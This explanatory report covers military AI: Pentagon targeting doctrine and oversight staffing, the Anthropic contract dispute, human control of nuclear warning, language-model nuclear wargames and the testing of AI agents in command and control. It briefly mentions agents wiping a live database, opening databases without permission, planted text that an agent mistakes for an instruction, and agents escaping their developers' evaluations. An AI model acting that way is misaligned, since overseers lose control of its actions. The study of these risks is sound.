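In April 2026, two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

According to the doctrine, a human in the loop currently initiates each action. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a move from about level 5 to level 6 or 7 on the ten-step scale. The chapter adds that fast-moving wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

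The new edition also has more on protecting civilians. The Pentagon approved it weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but Bloomberg could not establish whether the war with Iran had influenced the text.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This could be true of current practice even if the doctrine describes a different future. Whether it is true also depends on what the official meant by AI, since Phalanx can already select and strike targets autonomously without machine learning.

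Directive 3000.09 already permits weapons that act under human monitoring, and even weapons that act without it, after senior review, so the chapter changes less than it may seem to. But official doctrine now treats removing people from the loop as the likely direction of change, and staff officers will read that doctrine when they plan, train and ask for equipment.

### A new command and fewer testers

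On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer, and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

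A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes congressional support as doubtful. The planners point out in their memo that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

The command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", including some over buying equipment. Directive 3000.09 makes the army, navy and air force departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing a weapon, training its operators and arranging its legal review. A revised directive would have to make clear which of those duties the new command takes on. A command whose purpose is rapid adoption would have a strong reason to regard its own weapons as ready, which makes independent testing more important.

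The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's main independent tester. Under the directive, it oversees standards for realistic tests, judges whether weapons under its oversight have met them, approves test plans for major programmes and sets rules for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work there, but every retrained version of a learned component adds to the office's work.

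The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's Responsible AI strategy, but the Pentagon office in charge of that strategy is short of staff too. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that congressional auditors found 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts unfinished in April 2026. The office had filled three of its ten posts.

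The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some for weapons and some for other tasks. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the directive requires a monitoring system before autonomous weapons that need senior review can be fielded, so it is worrying that these officials couldn't answer.

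### May a supplier limit lawful uses?

Early in 2026 the Pentagon was using AI models from Anthropic, an American company, and wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions from its terms, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it.

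The Pentagon said it had no interest in either of the prohibited uses, so the dispute was largely about who would decide in future. It argues that authority belongs to an elected president, who commands the armed forces through people answerable to him, within legal limits set by Congress and the courts, and that a company has no place in that chain. If a company's terms could rule out a lawful operation, an unelected executive would have a veto over a commander, possibly in the middle of a war. Bondar and Mande use a similar argument for government ownership of the software that directs drones, which they want to protect from "CEO-level decisions".

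Anthropic's argument rests more on what the models can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law has not kept up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. A developer may know more than its customer about how a model fails. Directive 3000.09 is also less firm than a contract, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own policy, while a contract binds both sides. Companies are also normally free to choose what they sell and on what terms.

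The two arguments are largely about different questions. Officials deciding whether to field a weapon should give heavy weight to a developer's evidence that its model is unfit for the task, but that evidence doesn't give the developer the right to make the decision. The government has the right to decide how to fight, but this doesn't entitle it to a particular company's product, and it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The designation went further because it threatened Anthropic's business with other customers.

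Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the government's control over its AI supply during a war than to the company's financial losses. Neither interim ruling settled whether a supplier may limit lawful military uses.

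Memorandum 11 adopts the Pentagon's position for future contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The rule clearly covers a company that could switch off a model remotely, and it could also cover a contract clause that forbids certain uses. A model that refuses some tasks because of its training is a harder case, since nobody changed it after delivery.

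### What would make human control meaningful?

Critics of the American standard often propose "meaningful human control" instead. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a detailed analysis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible only for what they control.
2. Control in this sense doesn't mean causing every movement directly. An action is under a person's control if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. This premise comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.
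3. When people act through an autonomous machine, the process includes the machine as well as its designers, commanders and operators.
4. The whole process must therefore respond to those people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts of the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this tracking.
5. For the process to be someone's own, at least one person involved in designing or using the machine must understand what it can do, and must recognise that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. They call this tracing.
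6. Human control over a weapon is therefore meaningful only if both tracking and tracing hold.

On this account, having a human in the loop is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Patriot's commanders had good reason to spare a returning British Tornado, but the software's criteria could not distinguish the aircraft from a missile. The system therefore failed to track the commanders' reasons, even though the crew could have withheld fire. Auto GCAS, by contrast, takes over from an unconscious pilot without anyone's approval, and in doing so does what the pilot and the designers want.

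The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A critic could object that a machine that reliably does what its commander would have wanted is just a good machine, and that nobody is controlling it when it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that people control the machine by building and deploying it to behave that way, and that tracing ensures somebody answers for the result.

A more practical objection is that the conditions are too vague to test. Testers would need to know which reasons are relevant, how reliably a weapon must respond to them, and how well a person must understand the weapon. Without these details, two governments could accept the same definition and still disagree about which weapons meet it.

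Evaluators can measure parts of the account. To test tracking, they could show a weapon's software pairs of scenes that differ in one important fact, such as a red cross on a lorry, and count how often its choice changes as it should. To test tracing, they could ask commanders to predict what the weapon will do in unfamiliar scenes. A commander who is right only 60% of the time has little basis for claiming to understand the weapon.

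Such tests can reveal a lack of control, but they can't determine how many correct answers are enough. They also work poorly for reasons that don't correspond to a visible fact, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. So the objection has some force, but it applies at least as much to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no measurable conditions.

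### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments have faced the same definition problem in more than a decade of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The text left open whether the eventual rules would be legally binding.

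Campaigners hoped that a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November would settle that. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports. The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words.

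The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The conference did not rule out a binding agreement, but the governments that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again when the two years end.

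The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Directive 3000.09 bans neither kind. An autonomous weapon meant for use against people can't qualify for the defensive exemptions, but the Pentagon may field it if the senior reviewers approve. The laws of war apply with or without a new treaty, and already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm.

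Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single government has a veto, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines took a similar route in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. The United States and Russia never joined it, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours announced they were leaving.

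## Nuclear warning and launch decisions

Several officials share the decision to field an autonomous weapon, but in the United States only the president may order the use of a nuclear weapon. A president facing an apparent missile attack would have minutes to decide, and would know of it only through sensors, computers and warning staff.

### How the United States divides nuclear authority

| Step | Who or what acts | Main check |
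|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a launch, and ground radars later track the missiles | The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical signals |
| Assessment | Warning staff at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command, judge whether the attack is real | They can contact the sensor sites directly |
| Decision | The president | Advice only |
| Authentication | Officers confirm the president's identity with secret codes and send out the order | The codes must match |
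| Launch | Crews check the order against their own codes | At least two people must act together |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. In these systems, machines do much of the first step and people carry out the last three.

The US president may ask for advice but doesn't need the agreement of military advisers or Congress to order the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. This power rests largely on policy tradition. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces it to a National Security Council paper of 1948, which left the decision to the "Chief Executive". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* explains that fear of a sudden Soviet attack later shaped the launch procedures, which emphasise speed.

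Authentication stops an impostor from ordering a nuclear launch, and two-person rules stop an officer from launching alone, but neither safeguard prevents a president from ordering a launch in response to a false warning. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that past reforms aimed to prevent unauthorised launches, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. Members of the armed forces must carry out every legal launch order, so few safeguards would stop a mistaken one.

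Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, distinguishes nuclear command and control from the hardware and software that support it. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the greatest risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe rather than from giving it control of the weapons.

### What is known about Russia

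Russia discloses much less. Its 2026 report to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) refers to strict oversight by the country's "highest military and political leadership". The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are widely believed to each have a communications briefcase, but outsiders don't know whether the president needs the others' agreement to order a launch.

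The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", in case an attack killed its leaders. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it passes the authority to launch from the leaders to a lower-level official. Perimeter therefore keeps a person in the loop.

Some experts want an AI system that would retaliate automatically after a nuclear attack. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under 30 minutes, and in an article summarised by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, the political scientist Nathan Orlando warns that newer weapons could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. An automatic system would retaliate even if an attack had destroyed part of the command network. Earlier survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may also make nuclear threats more believable, because it leaves people less room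 to back down. But having less room to back down would be disastrous after a false alarm.

### Three false alarms and what stopped them

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | What stopped the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | 1,400 Soviet missiles | Test data in the live warning system | Staff found that the sensors had detected nothing |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty computer chip | Staff compared the screens with NORAD's own data and the sensors |
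| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches | Stanislav Petrov judged that the attack made no sense |

In 1979, an officer woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that NORAD was reporting a Soviet attack. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. The archive says NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says the staff recognised the error in three. To find the cause, NORAD set up a review board, modelled on those that investigate aircraft accidents, which spent four months on tests and analysis (NORAD, 1980).

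In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused false warnings of a missile attack. To check that the lines were working, a NORAD computer constantly sent other headquarters messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits, and false attacks appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The same computer supplied both sets of screens, so they only seemed to support each other. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

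Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at a Soviet warning centre, had less evidence to check the warning against, because ground radars could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States. His instructions were to report the warning to his superiors as an attack, but he reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than the five missiles in the warning, and treated the alarm as false. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the Vincennes interpreted new information about the airliner to fit the threat they expected.

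Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. That seems too confident, because they could have waited for the radars, which would have shown no missiles. Petrov's judgement still mattered, because it stopped the warning before it reached people who had less time to decide and were more afraid.

### What one alarm is worth

Petrov's reasoning can be put in terms of probability. The chance that a warning reflects a real attack depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how accurate the sensor is.

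As a hypothetical example, suppose that on any given day the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000,000 and the chance that a sensor raises a false alarm is 1 in 10,000. The sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks. Over a million days there would be, on average, one attack and about 100 false alarms. A single alarm would therefore mean only about a 1 per cent chance of attack, even though the sensor is wrong on very few days.

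A second sensor that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently would raise a false alarm on only one in 10,000 of the days when the first did, so the expected number of joint false alarms in a million days would be 0.01. Both sensors would detect a real attack about 98 per cent of the time. If both raised an alarm, the chance of an attack would therefore be about 99 per cent.

But suppose the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms. There would be about 50 joint false alarms for each real attack, and two alarms would mean only about a 2 per cent chance of attack. In symbols, the chance of an attack after two alarms is

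*P* = *ad*² / [*ad*² + (1 − *a*)*fr*]

where *a* is the chance of an attack, *d* the chance that each sensor detects it, *f* the first sensor's false-alarm rate, and *r* the chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm. With *r* at 1 in 10,000, *P* is 99 per cent. With *r* at 1 in 100, it is already down to about 50 per cent. The second sensor can be excellent by itself and still add little, if it tends to fail when the first one does.

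Petrov's observation changes *d*. If only one in a hundred real attacks would begin with five missiles, while false alarms usually show that few, the 1 per cent chance of a real attack after a single alarm falls to about 0.01 per cent.

The least certain number is *a*, the daily chance of an attack, because nobody can measure it. In a severe crisis, officials might put it at 1 in 1,000. A single alarm from the same sensor would then mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. A leader who overestimates this chance will therefore put too much trust in the alarm.

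A computer's stated confidence cannot replace this calculation. According to Orlando, on 5 October 1960 a radar station in Greenland warned of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, but the radar had picked up echoes from the moon rising over Norway.

### How learned components could share mistakes

Using satellites and radars together helps because they tend to fail in different ways. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. The rising moon has returned a radar echo, but it did not look like a rocket launch to a satellite. Machine learning components could make the two systems' failures less independent, because the components' mistakes depend on their training data as well as on the sensor.

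Suppose one company trains a classifier for satellite images and another trains one for radar tracks, both using the same library of simulated attacks and harmless launches. The library has no example of a large space rocket breaking up soon after launch. If that happens, both sensors will detect several objects climbing fast, and both classifiers may label them a group of attacking missiles, the closest match they have learned. The warning staff would then see two systems agree on an attack, even though both sensors had worked correctly.

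Engineers could create the same problem by building both classifiers from one pre-trained model or by using one program to merge the two reports. A language model that summarised all the evidence for a commander would be another shared component, much like the computer that supplied both sets of screens in 1980.

Buying the classifiers from different companies would not be enough to prevent this. Testers would need to give both classifiers the same harmless events and count how often both raise a false alarm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the second classifier repeats fewer than one in 100 of the first one's false alarms, they would need about 300 false alarms from the first, none of them repeated by the second. Collecting that many would take more than 8,000 years at the invented rate of one every 10,000 days. Testers would therefore have to stage the events, which limits the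 test to events that somebody has imagined.

### Why testing is weakest here

Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack. Developers can record test launches and space launches, but these usually involve one rocket at a time, so a large attack has to be simulated. A classifier trained on simulated attacks learns its developers' assumptions about what an attack would look like. If other engineers test it on exercises based on the same assumptions, it may score very well and still miss a real attack that doesn't fit them.

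The armed forces could record what a new component would have decided while the current system stayed in charge. This would measure false alarms under real conditions, but slowly. Ten years without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1,200 days. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 days would take 82 years without a false alarm, and any retraining in that time would mean starting again. The trial would provide almost no evidence about how well the component detects attacks unless there was a war.

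Exercise data must resemble an attack to be useful, so it can be mistaken for one. In 1979, such data reached the people who had to decide whether an attack was real. NORAD responded by building a separate site for developing and testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. After the 1980 alarms, it changed the format of the line-check messages and improved the error checking. These were good repairs for faults that engineers could trace. But in 1985 GAO found that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that its central command centre did not yet have an uninterruptible power supply.

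It is unclear how soon learned components will take on a large part of this work. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that the Pentagon is for now more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work than for nuclear operations, although it is making some progress on AI to protect nuclear communications from cyberattack. But software used in a conventional war can also shape what leaders believe about a nuclear threat. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) cites a claim that a false, AI-written intelligence report brought Washington and Beijing close to war in spring 2026. The claim may be exaggerated, but such a report would not have had to pass any test designed for a nuclear warning system.

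### Language models in nuclear wargames

Officials might also ask a language model what to do about a warning. Researchers have had such models play leaders in simulated crises to study how they reason.

An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth et al. (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

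In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two rival nuclear powers through crises over allies, resources or the survival of a government.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one. Only that model received notice of the accident.

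Payne reports how often each model reached four levels of escalation. His percentages correspond to these counts out of 14, with both sides of each model's game against itself included:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

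Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, but this figure doesn't measure nuclear use, because signals include alerts and posturing. All-out war was rare, and Gemini was the only model to choose it. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war twice. Payne attributes both cases to the accident rule, which turned a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign into all-out war, although some of his footnotes describe all-out war as the model's choice.

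No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats usually failed, with opponents de-escalating after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in Payne's games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. A tester who had tried only games without deadlines might have considered the model safe. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because he built the deadlines into particular crises. But a real missile warning always comes with a deadline, so anyone testing a model for this work should include one.

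There are good reasons to doubt that these games predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. The models acted as leaders, whereas an adviser proposes options to someone who can reject them. The game described one leader as tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that a country would lose its allies if it backed down. The models may therefore have been aggressive because they were playing their roles well. Every game also had a winner and no real casualties. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people given the same roles would have been more restrained. Payne says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

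These objections weaken any claim about how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike. They weaken less the finding that a model's behaviour can change sharply with the framing, because officials would also have to choose how to describe the crisis to the model. Unlike games between models, a randomised exercise in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong would measure how a model's advice changes officials' decisions. Air defence crews could be tested in the same way.

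### What governments have promised

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects similar statements by other governments, which differ in what they cover.

| Statement | What people are to control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
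|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if "critical" |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not expressly |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | Not expressly |
| China, 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with people taking "ultimate responsibility" | Not expressly |
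| India, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Not expressly |
| United States, 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement to play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |

The narrower promises would allow software to detect an attack, judge it real and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. The American wording is better because it also covers the information that reaches the president. However, it doesn't specify what the "human in the loop" must do. An officer who just reads out a machine's assessment would arguably satisfy it, but only an officer who checked the raw data from two sensors could have caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

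The nuclear powers have resisted broader international rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI used in them. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. In committee, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although it takes note of British and French policy. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

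China and the United States returned to the subject when Xi met President Trump in September 2026. In their accounts of the meeting, China repeated that AI must stay under human control, and the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure includes a means of verification. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

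More time would help whatever definition they chose. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), suggests automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and wants governments to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. If leaders did not have to respond before the missiles landed, warning staff could wait for more evidence, and within half an hour they would know an alarm was false because no missiles had landed. But a country can safely wait only if enough of its weapons would survive a real attack, along with someone who has the authority to use them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to deal with that problem.

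## AI agents in military command and control

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to give commanders AI agents for battle management and targeting. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and memory. An officer might ask one to watch for signs that an enemy is preparing to launch missiles. The agent would decide for itself which databases to search, what to look up next and what to report.

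### What the Pentagon has announced

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, using technology from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

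Officials promise that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. On the ten-step scale of automation, choosing an action would be at about level 3 or 4, where software narrows the options or suggests one. As on the warship, the earlier stages are more automated, because the agents select which sources to consult and which findings to report.

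In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) described the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

The June announcement also includes a promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding, but it doesn't give test results or specify how accurate the agents must be. The January strategy called for users to demonstrate each project within six months. Testers need to know how often a system fails, and a demonstration can show only that it works on one occasion. The Pentagon has longer experience with Maven, the AI-assisted targeting software that more than 100,000 people were using by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but the number of users doesn't measure accuracy.

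Experts disagree about how much agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He points out that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each word or word fragment it handles, so it can't reliably solve a problem that needs more. An agent can partly get around this limit by taking more steps or by passing a calculation to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, the founder of an AI company, told the outlet that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a business whose agent had wiped a live database.

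The number of agents is also a problem. In May, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress that one internal platform had already deployed more than 60,000 agents for work such as searching legislation (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). An intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

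### From classifiers to agents

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published sixteen months before Agent Network, explains why even a classifier is hard to test. A tiny change in a classifier's input may sharply change its output, and no theory predicts where this will happen, so design of experiments tends to make the classifier look more predictable than it is.

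The guidebook recommends separate tests of average and worst-case performance. For the worst case, testers look for failures between the planned test points and use each result to choose the next test. They should also check what the developers are rewarding. If a contractor earns a bonus for a chemical detector that misses no attacks, training may produce one that raises so many false alarms that soldiers can't use it.

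This advice suits the warship's classifier, because a tester can feed it recorded tracks one at a time and compare each label with the correct one. The guidebook describes testing generative AI, which includes the language models inside most agents, as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions.

Testers have to judge an agent's whole sequence of steps, which researchers call a trajectory, as well as its answer. Before answering whether a convoy is heading for a border, an agent might search satellite reports, read two of them, run a program that estimates the convoy's speed, save a note, and query a subordinate agent, or subagent, about how much fuel the trucks carry. The answer could be right even though the agent misread a report or used a database it had no permission to open. An enemy could also plant text in one of the reports that the agent mistakes for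 an instruction.

### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that looks almost perfect in a one-step test would therefore make at least one error in 63 per cent of these longer tasks. It would need about 99.9 per cent accuracy at each step to complete 90 per cent of them without an error.

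Errors are not fully independent, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. An agent that misreads a report at step 5 may build the next twenty steps on the misreading. For the same average accuracy, this clustering produces more error-free runs than independent errors would, but also some runs with many errors. In an extreme case, an agent could get every step wrong in one run out of 100 and make no errors in the others. Its average accuracy per step would still be 99 per cent, and 99 per cent of its runs would be error-free.

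Agents can also correct some of their errors, for example by noticing that a search has failed and trying again. If an agent corrected half of its errors before they did any harm, its chance of success over 100 steps would rise from 37 to about 61 per cent, and if it corrected nine in ten, to about 90 per cent. But a plausible false report is harder to notice than a failed search, and some mistakes, such as sending an enemy's position to the wrong headquarters, are irreversible. The figure of 37 per cent shows that one-step tests can mislead, but it is a poor prediction for any particular agent, so testers have to run whole tasks many times.

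### When good tests support the wrong conclusion

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask how much confidence in military AI agents existing test methods can justify. They base their analysis on the assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument connecting the two. The claim needs evidence to support it, and evidence can inform a decision only if it bears on a claim. They are mostly concerned with cases that have a claim and evidence but lack a sound argument between them.

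Suppose the claim is that an agent will warn a naval staff of approaching hostile ships throughout a three-month deployment. The evidence is 500 exercises, in which the agent gave the warning 490 times. To get from one to the other, somebody must argue that the exercises matched the deployment in four respects:

- the system was the same
- the conditions were similar
- the exercises were a fair sample of the situations that will arise
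- the score measured what the staff needs

Richard and colleagues argue mainly that test results can be sound and meet every official requirement, yet still be an unreliable guide to how an agent will perform in the field. After two months at sea, for example, an agent may have a memory full of earlier contacts, consult sources that were not included in the exercises, and work with two new subagents. Even if the testers did everything properly, the 98 per cent success rate they measured applies to the system as it was before these changes.

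To find out what established methods take for granted, they screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO guidance, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions in four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can represent many | It makes up its own sequences of actions, and similar requests can lead to very different ones |
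| | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses sources during the task |
| | The connected tools and systems are fixed | Tools and subagents can join after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Small differences grow from step to step, and memory links one trial to the next |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
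| | The objective is fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts that pass their own tests behave the same way together | Agents pass each other free text that no specification covers |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | It works fast, changes over time and delegates tasks out of the operator's sight |

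The 2025 guidebook already covered some of this, warning testers about systems that keep learning in service, unexpected interactions between components, and people who work badly with a machine. Richard and colleagues add to this by showing how many parts of the usual argument an agent can weaken at once, without anyone changing its software.

The researchers acknowledge clear limits to their evidence. They tested no agents, found their interviewees through their own contacts, and inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods. Secret programmes may have solved some of these problems, and published guidance covers little of what experienced testers do informally. But AI developers, who know their models best, have had similar trouble. In 2026, their own evaluations failed to contain some of the agents they were testing.

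Armies rely on human staff officers without any such proof, even though officers also remember things, choose their sources and change their minds. But officers have training and a track record, and they differ from one another. If forty headquarters use copies of the same agent, all forty may make the same mistake at the same time.

The extent of the problem also depends on the agent's design. An agent with a fixed list of sources, no subagents and memory that is cleared after each task would satisfy several of the eight assumptions fairly well. It would also be less useful, so the buyer has to decide how much usefulness to give up for stronger evidence.

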